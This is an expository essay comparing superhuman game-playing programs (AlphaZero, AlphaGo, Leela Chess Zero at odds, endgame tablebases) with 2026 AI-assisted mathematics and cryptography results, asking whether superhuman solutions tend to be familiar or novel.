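In chess and Go, we can observe how players far above human level behave. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, in 2016. Later programs are much stronger. The games also lack most of the difficulties that an agent meets in the world. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can play a million practice games without doing any damage. The main difficulty left is computational hardness, because there are far too many possible games to check them all.

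### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone, without studying human games. For any position, its neural network gives each legal move a probability, which serves as a first guess about which moves deserve attention. It also rates the position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

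A search then looks ahead from the position, one line of moves at a time. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N).

Here Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, T is the total number of tries for all moves, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. A natural-looking move with P = 0.6 has been tried 79 times and has a Q of 0.10, so it scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/80 = 0.175. An odd-looking move with P = 0.1 has been tried four times and has a Q of 0, so it scores 0 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.2. The search therefore tries the odd move next. If the results are good, Q rises and the move gets more tries. After a few hundred tries, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often.

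AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. The training software adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the choices the search made, and its values closer to the results of the games. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from. According to Joshi's *Search-contempt* (2025), the training for chess took 44 million games and probably cost tens of millions of dollars.

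### The case for familiar play

Ted Sanders's essay *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* (2023) uses AlphaZero to forecast what a superintelligence would do. (ANI is artificial narrow intelligence, which handles one kind of task, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, which handles nearly all of them.) According to the essay, AlphaZero wins the way people do, by controlling the centre, protecting its king, attacking weaknesses and restricting the opponent's pieces, but it does these things more effectively and consistently. It rediscovered openings that people have played for centuries, and it found no shortcut to victory. Experts can usually see the point of its moves, though sometimes only after playing out a few variations. Human players have learned from it to push the pawns at the edge of the board a little more often and to worry less about giving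 up a pawn to restrict the opponent, but their game has not changed much.

Most of this agrees with DeepMind's account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). During training, AlphaZero independently discovered each of the twelve most popular human openings, though it later stopped playing some. According to the essay, AlphaZero crushed Stockfish, then the strongest chess program, after less than 24 hours of training. According to the paper, the training took nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. In the main match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839.

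"Crushing" is a strong word for that result. Chess players use the Elo system, in which a player rated d points above the opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

counting a draw as half a point. AlphaZero scored 57 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of only about 50 points. The essay also counts 24 losses in 1,200 games, as evidence that AlphaZero was not invincible. Those games come from DeepMind's first version of the paper, in 2017, and they began from the twelve popular openings, which AlphaZero had not necessarily chosen. In the 2018 match it lost 0.6 per cent of its games, not 2 per cent.

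The claim about human concepts rests on research into the network's internal computations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that simple formulas could recover many concepts chess players use, such as the balance of material, from the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. This shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it as a person would. Sanders acknowledges that the network also computes many things nobody can interpret.

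Sanders then extends the argument to industry. A superintelligence asked how to make more paperclips would probably recommend good equipment, cheap but suitable metal, large factories near their sources of energy, and stocks along the delivery routes. If asked for a fusion power plant, it would start from the known ways of confining hot plasma, run imperfect simulations, and choose experiments to improve its designs. It would be "doing what we're doing already—just smarter, faster, and more efficient." Sanders argues that the laws of physics constrain a superintelligence as much as us, so a design that makes the best use of those laws should look like something people have at least considered.

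Chess supports the forecast about paperclips better than the one about fusion. Millions of people had tested the standard openings over several centuries, so it isn't surprising that AlphaZero also played the good ones. Paperclip makers have also had a long time to find out what works. Nobody has yet built a commercial fusion plant, so there is no proven human method for a superintelligence to rediscover. "Something people had considered" is also a weak test of familiarity, because an idea that experts considered and rejected would still be an unfamiliar solution if it turned out to work.

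### Move 37 and the case for novelty

Go supplies examples of this kind. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory. On move 37 of the second game of the 2016 match, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Players had long believed that such a move gave the opponent too much territory along the side, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo, which unlike AlphaZero had learned partly from human games, estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000. The move turned out to help AlphaGo in the centre of the board, and AlphaGo won the game.

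Move 37 was unfamiliar, but professionals could soon explain what it gained. It also did not win the game by itself, and AlphaGo had to keep playing well over the 174 moves that followed. Humans can find such unlikely moves too. In the fourth game, Lee played one that AlphaGo had also given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played, and AlphaGo replied badly and lost.

One reader of the essay gave a more general example. Go programs now play openings that experts in 2015 thought were bad, such as invading a corner very early at the point where the third lines cross. Professionals have since adopted them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After AlphaGo, players departed from all previously recorded games more often, and their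 new moves were better than earlier new moves. The study used a superhuman Go program to judge the moves, so players who copied such programs would score well. Still, the programs win, so agreement with them is a reasonable sign of quality.

Chess has hidden ideas too, though they are harder to find. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for patterns in AlphaZero's network that separated the line of play it chose from a worse one. They kept a pattern only if it helped another network learn and fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. Then they tested four top grandmasters on positions that illustrated the patterns, showed them AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tested them again on new ones. All four improved. The evidence is weak, because the study had only four players and no control group, and some of the gain may have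 come from practice with the format. But the result suggests that AlphaZero used ideas that the best players did not know, and that the players could learn some of them from examples.

The nearest thing to a secret winning trick works against machines. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It learned to build a large ring around a group of KataGo's stones, and KataGo failed to detect the danger until it was too late. The trick won more than 97 per cent of games, although the attacking program was so weak in other ways that amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. The trick was both an unfamiliar solution and a shortcut, because it won without playing Go well. Millions of games of self-play had not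 revealed it.

Critics of the essay argue that these examples show a trend. A superhuman player of noughts and crosses does nothing surprising, AlphaZero surprises chess players a little, and Go programs surprise Go players more. If strangeness increases with the number of possible strategies, a superintelligence's strategies in the real world should be stranger still. Yudkowsky, who regards most of the world as a rich domain, commented that chess is much closer to noughts and crosses than to the real world. He compared a superintelligence's advantage to that of present-day Russia in a war against the whole eleventh-century world. Another reader replied that the comparison depends on Russia already having factories and weapons, and asked how well 200 people with only modern knowledge would do. The same reader thought the returns to intelligence might fall off sooner in a complicated domain.

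Three games are a small sample, and there is another explanation for the difference between chess and Go. By 2017, grandmasters had been learning from superhuman chess programs for about twenty years, so AlphaZero's play looked less strange to them than it would have to the champions of 1980. Go professionals had not had this preparation, because no program before AlphaGo had beaten one of them without a handicap.

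Another objection is that chess may contain no shortcuts for AlphaZero to find, whereas the physical world evidently does. Living cells are tiny machines that copy themselves from common materials, so one of the essay's readers asked why a superintelligence that wanted paperclips would settle for ordinary factories. This is a good reason not to treat chess as typical, but it doesn't show how much detail designing such a machine would require mastering. The only process known to have produced cells took a very long time and an enormous number of trials.

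### Playing without a queen

Sanders also made a prediction that is easier to test. AlphaZero's rating is about 3500. Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster who has worked on chess programs for decades, estimates that a pawn is worth about 200 points. Without its queen, AlphaZero should therefore play at about 1500, the level of an ordinary club player, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably beat it.

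With a lead of 1,000 points, the Elo formula gives the grandmaster

1 / (1 + 10^(−2.5)) ≈ 0.997,

or about one lost game in three hundred. The subtraction treats the queen as worth ten pawns. The usual textbook value of nine would put AlphaZero at 1700, and the grandmaster would score 99 per cent. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that a queen is worth only about eight pawns at the start of a game. That would put AlphaZero at 1900, and the grandmaster would still score 97 per cent.

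DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same design. They have adapted it for odds games, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, and anyone can play it on the website Lichess. In early 2024 the results were not far from the prediction. The project's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the program's strength without a queen at about 1800 in rapid games, on Lichess's own rating scale.

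It has improved a great deal since then. The results below come from the Jerusalem report, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and three forum threads where Kaufman, who runs the programs on two home computers, discussed the games: *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025), *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025). The times are for the whole game, with a few seconds added for each move.

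| Leela's handicap | Time per player | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 3 min + 2 s | Lichess players, March and April 2025 | Even against a Lichess rating of 2767 |
| Queen, with the opponent missing a knight | 3 min + 1 s | International masters and grandmasters, 2026 | Only one player, Jeffery Xiong, came out ahead (20–14) |
| Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, 2025 | Leela won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
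| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | Players rated 2166 on average, November 2025 | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | Leela won 13, drew 2, lost 1 |

So the prediction was wrong for fast games. Nikita Petrov, a grandmaster with a Lichess rating of 2900, won 21 games, lost 79 and drew 15 with an extra queen, according to Kaufman. He scored 25 per cent, while the arithmetic above implies at least 97 per cent. Even when he also had the first move, he scored only 40 per cent. Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, only drew a short match at queen odds with even less time on the clock. By December 2025, according to the Leela Chess Zero project, a person needed nearly the strength of an international master, a title that usually goes to players rated around 2400, to break even against Leela in three-minute games.

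Human players do much better with more time. Kaufman reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that at 78 he generally loses to the queenless program in blitz (games of a few minutes) but generally beats it in longer, rapid games. In the Jerusalem tournament the human players had 90 minutes each while Leela moved at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's report estimates that the slower pace was worth about 600 rating points to them, and guesses that an adult rated about 2000 would score evenly against Leela in slow games if Leela started without two knights. A queen is a bigger loss than two knights, so a grandmaster rated 2500 with an extra queen should score at least 95 per cent. The prediction is therefore probably right for serious tournament games, although the essay set no time limit.

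It may also be right about AlphaZero itself, because the programs in the table are not simply copies of it. Joshi explains that AlphaZero's method does badly at odds because the search uses the same network for both sides, and so assumes the opponent will reply about as well as it would. When it is a queen down, it therefore rates every trap as useless, since such an opponent would avoid it. Joshi tested the ordinary search, playing without a queen, against a fixed opponent. Its win rate rose from 23 per cent when it looked at 100 positions per move to 35 per cent with 800, then fell to 25 per cent with 20,000.

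Joshi's remedy was to make the search underestimate the opponent. After a set number of tries in a position where the opponent is to move, the search stops improving the opponent's replies and picks them at random, in the proportions it had reached by then. It keeps improving its own moves, so it can find traps that a hasty player would fall into. With this change, the program won 37, 58 and 82 per cent of games at the same three settings. But in April 2025 the limit at queen odds was 40 tries, and Kaufman thought this was why the program sometimes blundered in a single move.

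The volunteers also trained special networks by having a normal Leela network, or one already trained for odds, play without a piece against networks that imitate human players. Kaufman says this took between 100,000 and 500,000 games. So even in a closed game like chess, the program improved by learning how people go wrong, which can't be learned from the rules.

It nevertheless wins by quite ordinary means. It avoids exchanging pieces because, as Kaufman points out, it is better to be behind by nine to eight than by five to four. Chess teachers give losing players the same advice. It keeps the position complicated or closes it up, and waits. In Jerusalem, nobody who started a rook ahead beat it with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish, and some people lost with 90 to 92 per cent. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, in a typical loss the human's advantage shrinks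 gradually, then one serious error makes the game close, and several small errors follow. In the games where Leela gave up a queen for a knight, its opponents needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it.

Sanders was therefore largely right about how a superhuman player wins, but underestimated the handicap it can overcome. In fast chess, familiar methods overcame a handicap that an informed forecaster thought hopeless. This weakens the novelty claim, since a large advantage did not require strange ideas, but it also means that a lack of strange ideas is no reason to expect only modest results. The point at which more intelligence stops helping depends on the opponent, the time limit and the size of the handicap.

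### Perfect play in the endgame

When few pieces are left on the board, computers can play chess perfectly, not just better than humans. An endgame tablebase lists every possible position with certain pieces and the result of each with perfect play. To make one, a program starts from all the checkmates and works backwards. It marks every position from which a player can checkmate in one move, then every position where all the other side's moves lead to one of those, and so on until it can mark no more. The Syzygy tables, which volunteers completed in 2018, cover all endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings. They contain about 424 trillion positions and take up about 18 terabytes.

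Some of the results overturned human theory. For more than a century, textbooks taught that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops by reaching a particular formation near a corner. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson used a tablebase to show that the bishops nearly always win, though it may take more than 60 moves. The longest forced win with seven pieces takes 549 moves. In an ordinary game the defender could claim a draw before then, because the rules allow it after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

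Nobody can summarise how such a win works. For most of it, the pieces seem to wander around the board, and a grandmaster cannot tell which of two neighbouring positions is closer to checkmate. The moves are completely unfamiliar, but they involve no trick that a player could learn and use elsewhere. Each move is right because of what happens in an immense number of other positions.

The rules of chess fit on a page and imply every entry in the table, so this detail is reducible in principle. But the only known way to get all the entries from the rules is to work through the positions, so for a player at the board the entries behave like separate facts. Regularities among them let the tables use only about a third of a bit per position on average, but the compressed tables still fill several large disks.

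People can learn some of the simpler endings. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a rook when Thompson's computer defended perfectly. He failed to do it within fifty moves, studied the ending for a few weeks, and then won the rematch on the last move allowed. A short theory of the hardest endings may exist too, but nobody has found one. According to Kaufman, one of the volunteers who maintain Leela's odds programs connected them to the Syzygy tables. These programs can beat grandmasters after starting without a rook, but they still look up the answer in the tables when few enough pieces remain.

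## Mathematics in 2026: new ideas or very long proofs

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI system. The proof was 17 million lines of computer code, and no human had read all of them. A machine could prove such a theorem with an idea people had missed, or by working through more detail than people could manage, and the proof's length alone doesn't show which happened.

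Mathematics has fixed rules, as chess does. But the number of possible arguments is unlimited, so nobody can work through every one, as was done for the positions in the endgame tables.

### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, have no divisors except 1 and themselves. They thin out in an orderly way. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so near a billion about one in 21 is prime. Adding up these fractions gives an estimate of about 50,849,200 primes below a billion. The true number is 50,847,534, so the estimate is about 1,700 too high.

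The hypothesis, as the Clay Mathematics Institute explains, is about how far the primes deviate from this average. If it is true, the error in the estimate for the primes below x is never more than

√x × ln x / (8π)

once x is above a few thousand. For a billion, this comes to about 26,000. Before 2026, mathematicians could prove only much weaker limits.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function,

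ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

where s is a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. (The sum makes sense only when the real part is greater than 1, but there is a standard way to extend the function to other values.) The places where the function equals zero determine the error in the estimate. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error, and if its real part is β, the wave grows like x to the power β. The hypothesis says that every zero has a real part of exactly ½, apart from some well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. No wave then grows faster than √x.

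### How a computer checks a proof

Alpöge's proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A theorem in Lean is an exact statement, and a proof is a series of steps, each of which must follow by a fixed rule from the axioms or from something already proved. A small program called a kernel checks every step. People can trust the result without following the argument, but somebody has to read the statement and confirm that it means what it should.

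In this case the statement takes two lines. It was already part of Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean, and specialists had vetted it long before there was a proof. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that several independently written checkers accept it. The checking took little computing time. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the fastest program took three and a quarter minutes on 64 processor threads, and another took 28 minutes on 80.

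### How much of the length was necessary

Alpöge first said that the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages when written out in words. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later admitted this was a joke, and that he had made the text as long as he could because he finds big numbers funny. The real figure was about 60,000 pages. He added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

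He was soon proved right. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. Others have begun to write the argument out for human readers, including the number theorist Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and the mathematician Olga Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes several more.

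| Version | Length | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof, 20 November | 17 million lines | Yes |
| Shorter Lean proof, readable edition, 25 November | 300,000 lines | Yes |
| Shorter Lean proof, compact edition, 25 November | 76,000 lines | Yes |
| Rubinstein's guide, draft of 22 November | 265 pages | No, it assumes thirteen unproved statements |
| Jimmie Adriazola's account, November | 73 pages | No, it takes some steps on trust |
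| Holtz's derivation, 2 December | A short paper | No, it leaves out the main arithmetic bound |

The compact edition is about 220 times shorter than the original, so more than 99.5 per cent of the original lines were unnecessary. Lines are only a rough measure, since the two editions of the shorter proof differ by a factor of four. A Lean proof also can't cite a published paper, so its author has to prove any theorem that Mathlib lacks, whereas a human author could cite it in a sentence. Even so, the original was long mainly because Claude can produce text quickly and Alpöge was in a hurry, so its length shows very little about how much detail the problem contains.

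The proof needs at most 76,000 lines, and nobody knows how much further it will shrink. At 40 lines to a page, that is still 1,900 pages. The human-readable versions look more encouraging, but they are incomplete in the same place. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), an online guide by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, separates a hard estimate about primes from the steps that turn it into a statement about zeros. Those steps are short and fairly easy to explain. Rubinstein and Holtz both leave the estimate at least partly unproved, so their work doesn't yet show that a short explanation of the estimate exists.

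Long first proofs have sometimes become very short. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to argue that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree, and his proof had a gap. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824. But the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, took well over 10,000 journal pages, and the shorter version that mathematicians have been writing since the 1980s will still run to thousands.

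McBurnett reports Alpöge's opinion that real difficulty is a sign that mathematicians haven't yet found the right concepts. This may well be true of the Riemann hypothesis, but it can't be true of every theorem. If a computer could calculate, from the length of any statement, a limit on how long its shortest proof could be, it could settle whether the statement has a proof by checking every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can settle this for all statements. So some short statements have only enormously long proofs, whatever concepts people invent within the same axioms. Mathematics, too, contains detail that no ingenuity can remove, though nobody has shown that proving the Riemann hypothesis requires much of it.

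The extra lines may still have been useful. Sernau's group started from a proof that a computer had already verified, so they could cut something and rerun the check to see whether the argument still held. Finding an untidy proof and then cleaning it up may have been faster than looking for a tidy one from the start.

### Old tools in a new arrangement

The proof descends from an argument that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis. The easier problem concerns equations such as y² = x³ + x + 1 in clock arithmetic, where the numbers start again from 0 when they reach a prime p. The task is to show that the number of solutions differs from p by no more than about 2√p. André Weil had done this for all such equations in the 1940s using deep geometry, but Stepanov's argument needed little more than polynomials.

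In outline, Stepanov builds a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, and does so many times over, as (x − 3)² equals zero twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If it has m repeats at each of the N solutions, then

N × m ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m.

If a polynomial of degree 1,050 has every solution as a root repeated ten times, there are at most 105 solutions. The skill is in getting many repeats without making the degree too high.

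Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Mathematicians detect repeats in a polynomial by differentiating it, which they can't do with a whole number. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got round this. Alpöge had seen two quite different ideas work in a simplified setting and guided Claude towards a similar situation for the real problem. There they imitated the repeats with theta lifts, a known operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another with a different kind of symmetry. Each lift in a chain acts as one more repeat. Claude suggested that, for a sum over the primes up to X, the chain should have about √X lifts, a detail Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". For the primes up to a million, this means about a thousand lifts in a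 row.

Naskręcki's guide explains how the rest follows. The lifts, together with other tools, limit a sum that measures how far the primes deviate from their average. For every x in certain stretches of numbers, each running from some Y to Y to the power 3/2 (from a million to a billion, for example), the sum stays below x to a power only slightly greater than ½. Such stretches occur arbitrarily far out. A zero with a real part of 0.6 would add a wave that grows like x to the power 0.6, which would eventually exceed the limit. So no zero has a real part greater than ½. Apart from the well-understood zeros, none has a real part smaller than ½ either, because the others come in pairs placed symmetrically about ½, and a zero at 0.4 would have a partner at 0.6.

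Most of the proof's tools already existed. On the day of the release, Terence Tao wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof appeared to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a large set of connections between number theory and symmetry. Torres reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

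The neuroscientist Tony Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, concludes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, and compares Claude's approach to the brute force with which Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He recalls that in March 2026 Tao thought a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Zador, who warns readers that he is not a mathematician, seems right that the ingredients were not new, but joining Stepanov's repeats to a chain of √X theta lifts looks a lot like the connection Tao had in mind. Claude's breadth helped, because few people know all of these areas well. Alpöge said that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

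The proof is an unfamiliar solution by the definition used here, because competent people had looked for one for more than a century and a half without proposing this. In the week before the release, the forecasting site Metaculus still put the likely date at 2035, according to Mowshowitz. It was less surprising to anyone following closely, because OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, had published a result related to Stepanov's method on 6 October. Alpöge's timeline begins with that result and ends on 16 November, so the decisive work took about six weeks and started from OpenAI's advance.

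In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) is unsure how much of Alpöge's success came from skill in using AI and how much from better models and more computing power, but supposes both contributed.

The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to AlphaGo's move 37. The comparison fits the shock better than the aftermath, because Go professionals could soon explain what the move gained. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the proof, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, and that this one does not meet that standard.

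This is a serious complaint about what mathematics is for, but it doesn't affect whether the method works. The complaint may also soon be out of date. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Plus Maths, 2026) reports that on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. McBurnett reports that within ten days of the release the company Axiom had extended the method, assuming three published theorems, to a family of related functions. Unlike the moves in a 549-move chess ending, an argument that others can reuse on a new problem within days must contain some general ideas, even if nobody has yet explained them well.

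### Long searches with short answers

Earlier in 2026, Claude had made progress on a related question, the proportion of the zeros that have a real part of ½. Mathematicians had proved that it is at least 41.6 per cent, and Claude raised this bound to 67.2 per cent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* quotes James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, who said the problem had needed "a new real idea" and this result seemed to provide one. Maynard saw no way to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself with this approach, and the proof in November used a different one.

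Claude had tried 650 ideas that failed, with 60 subordinate copies of itself vetting them. The humans in charge did little more than tell it to keep going. Anyone who uses the new idea can ignore the 650 failures. A long search doesn't support the detail claim if it ends in a short method that everyone can then use.

The clearest case is the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra. The conjecture is, roughly, that if a set of polynomials passes a certain test on its derivatives, another set of polynomials can undo it. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), Alpöge reported over the summer that Anthropic's Fable model had found a counterexample. A counterexample is a list of polynomials that passes the test, together with two different inputs that give the same output. Anyone with a computer algebra program can check it by routine calculation.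 The answer is short, even though mathematicians and their machines took 87 years to find it.

### Ten thousand agents and the equations of fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", which means that the speed becomes infinite at some point after a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they worked for

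10,000 × 88 = 880,000 hours,

or about 100 years. For people who work 2,000 hours a year it would be 440 years, more than most research groups put into anything. According to TechSpot, the computing cost millions of dollars.

It is harder to say how much of the method was new, because people dispute where it came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work, but its content is clearer. In a post on the day of OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) explained that Buckmaster and Alpöge had extended an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa to a related set of equations. The approach starts with a flow and repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to it. The larger motion makes each set of ripples grow exponentially, so that it dominates by the time the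 next, smaller set is added. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had managed this with a rather rough outside force, and Buckmaster and Alpöge made the force smooth.

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved, again with a lot of help from AI, that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. They used a computer to construct an approximate flow that repeats its own shape on smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao described this strategy as one of the expected paths, and experts had thought for some time that it would probably work if somebody could carry it out. This is the best case in mathematics for the view that superior solutions can be familiar, because competent people had already proposed the plan that solved a great problem.

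*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster on the events of September: "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." For fluids, the comparison fits in another way too, because Deep Blue also won by using known methods on a much larger scale.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the model solved or advanced 372 problems. OpenAI had given it about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, according to an earlier post by Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*. The model therefore made progress on roughly one in eleven.

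Mathematicians judged the best of these results to be highly original. One manuscript proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and says that the real parts of all the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. Tao called it the "biggest advance on the subject in 50 years", according to TechSpot. Quanta Magazine reported that human experts had worked through the argument, unlike those of other recent AI proofs, and that one mathematician found its implications "staggering". But Landymore reports that many mathematicians doubt the value of much of the rest because they find it too long and obscure to learn from.

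When a model tries 4,000 problems and succeeds on 372, those 372 will tend to be problems that suit it. An observer who sees only the successes may overestimate what the model can do on a problem chosen in advance. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, made this point about earlier results but argued that the Riemann hypothesis is different, because people had named it as a test for decades. That seems fair, and the proof removes the suspicion that AI can solve only problems that happen to be easy for it. However, it is still a single problem, and an expert guided the work for weeks.

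### Two ways to weaken a cipher

Two cryptography results from 2026 offer a neater comparison, because they reached similar ends by opposite means. RSA, a widely used kind of encryption, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. The public record for factoring such a number had been 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026 two people working with AI agents raised it to 862 bits and then, 16 days later, to 896. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) describes how the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and ran it on machines that would otherwise have been idle.

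Factoring an 896-bit number takes six or seven times as much computation as factoring an 829-bit one, according to the usual formula for the best known method, which dates from around 1990. The agents did engineering that people could have done but had not, and found no new way to factor numbers. The work still matters in practice. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, thinks many organisations could now break 1,024-bit keys.

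HAWK was a proposed method for signing electronic documents, designed to produce signatures that even a quantum computer could not forge. It was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had examined it for two years without finding a serious weakness. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a new attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of a key. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, before anyone depended on it.

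Halving the strength of a key from 128 bits to 64 reduces the number of possibilities an attacker has to try from about 2¹²⁸ to about 2⁶⁴. To gain as much by speed alone, the attacker would need a computer 2⁶⁴ times faster, which is about 18 billion billion. The attack on HAWK was both unfamiliar and a shortcut, and no amount of the engineering that set the RSA records would have equalled it. But an attacker can find such a shortcut only if one exists, and the weakness in HAWK doesn't imply that every cipher has one.

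### Why cheap checking helps both

Mathematics is an unusually good place for very long arguments. Rubinstein's check of the original Riemann proof covered 1,484,729 separate definitions, lemmas and theorems. Suppose that each had only one chance in a million of containing a mistake. The chance that all of them were right would be

(1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁴⁸⁴⁷²⁹ ≈ 0.23.

A sensible reader would bet against such a proof if it had not been mechanically checked, even if its author almost never made mistakes. Length doesn't make a mechanically checked proof less reliable. Alessandro Masullo's human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis, which appeared on the same day as Alpöge's, has 940 pages. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis.

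Quick checking helps invention just as much. Most strange ideas are wrong, and a mathematician can lose a year on one, which is why, as Scientific American notes, most serious mathematicians would not work on the Riemann hypothesis. A program that can discard a bad idea in minutes can try 650 of them. Self-play similarly let AlphaZero try odd moves in practice games with almost nothing to lose.

Even here, the check covers only what is written in Lean. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the Lean proof OpenAI released for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the accompanying written proof. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't verify the text that people read. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), only about 45 per cent of the 722 manuscripts came with code for a computer to check. OpenAI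 withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error.

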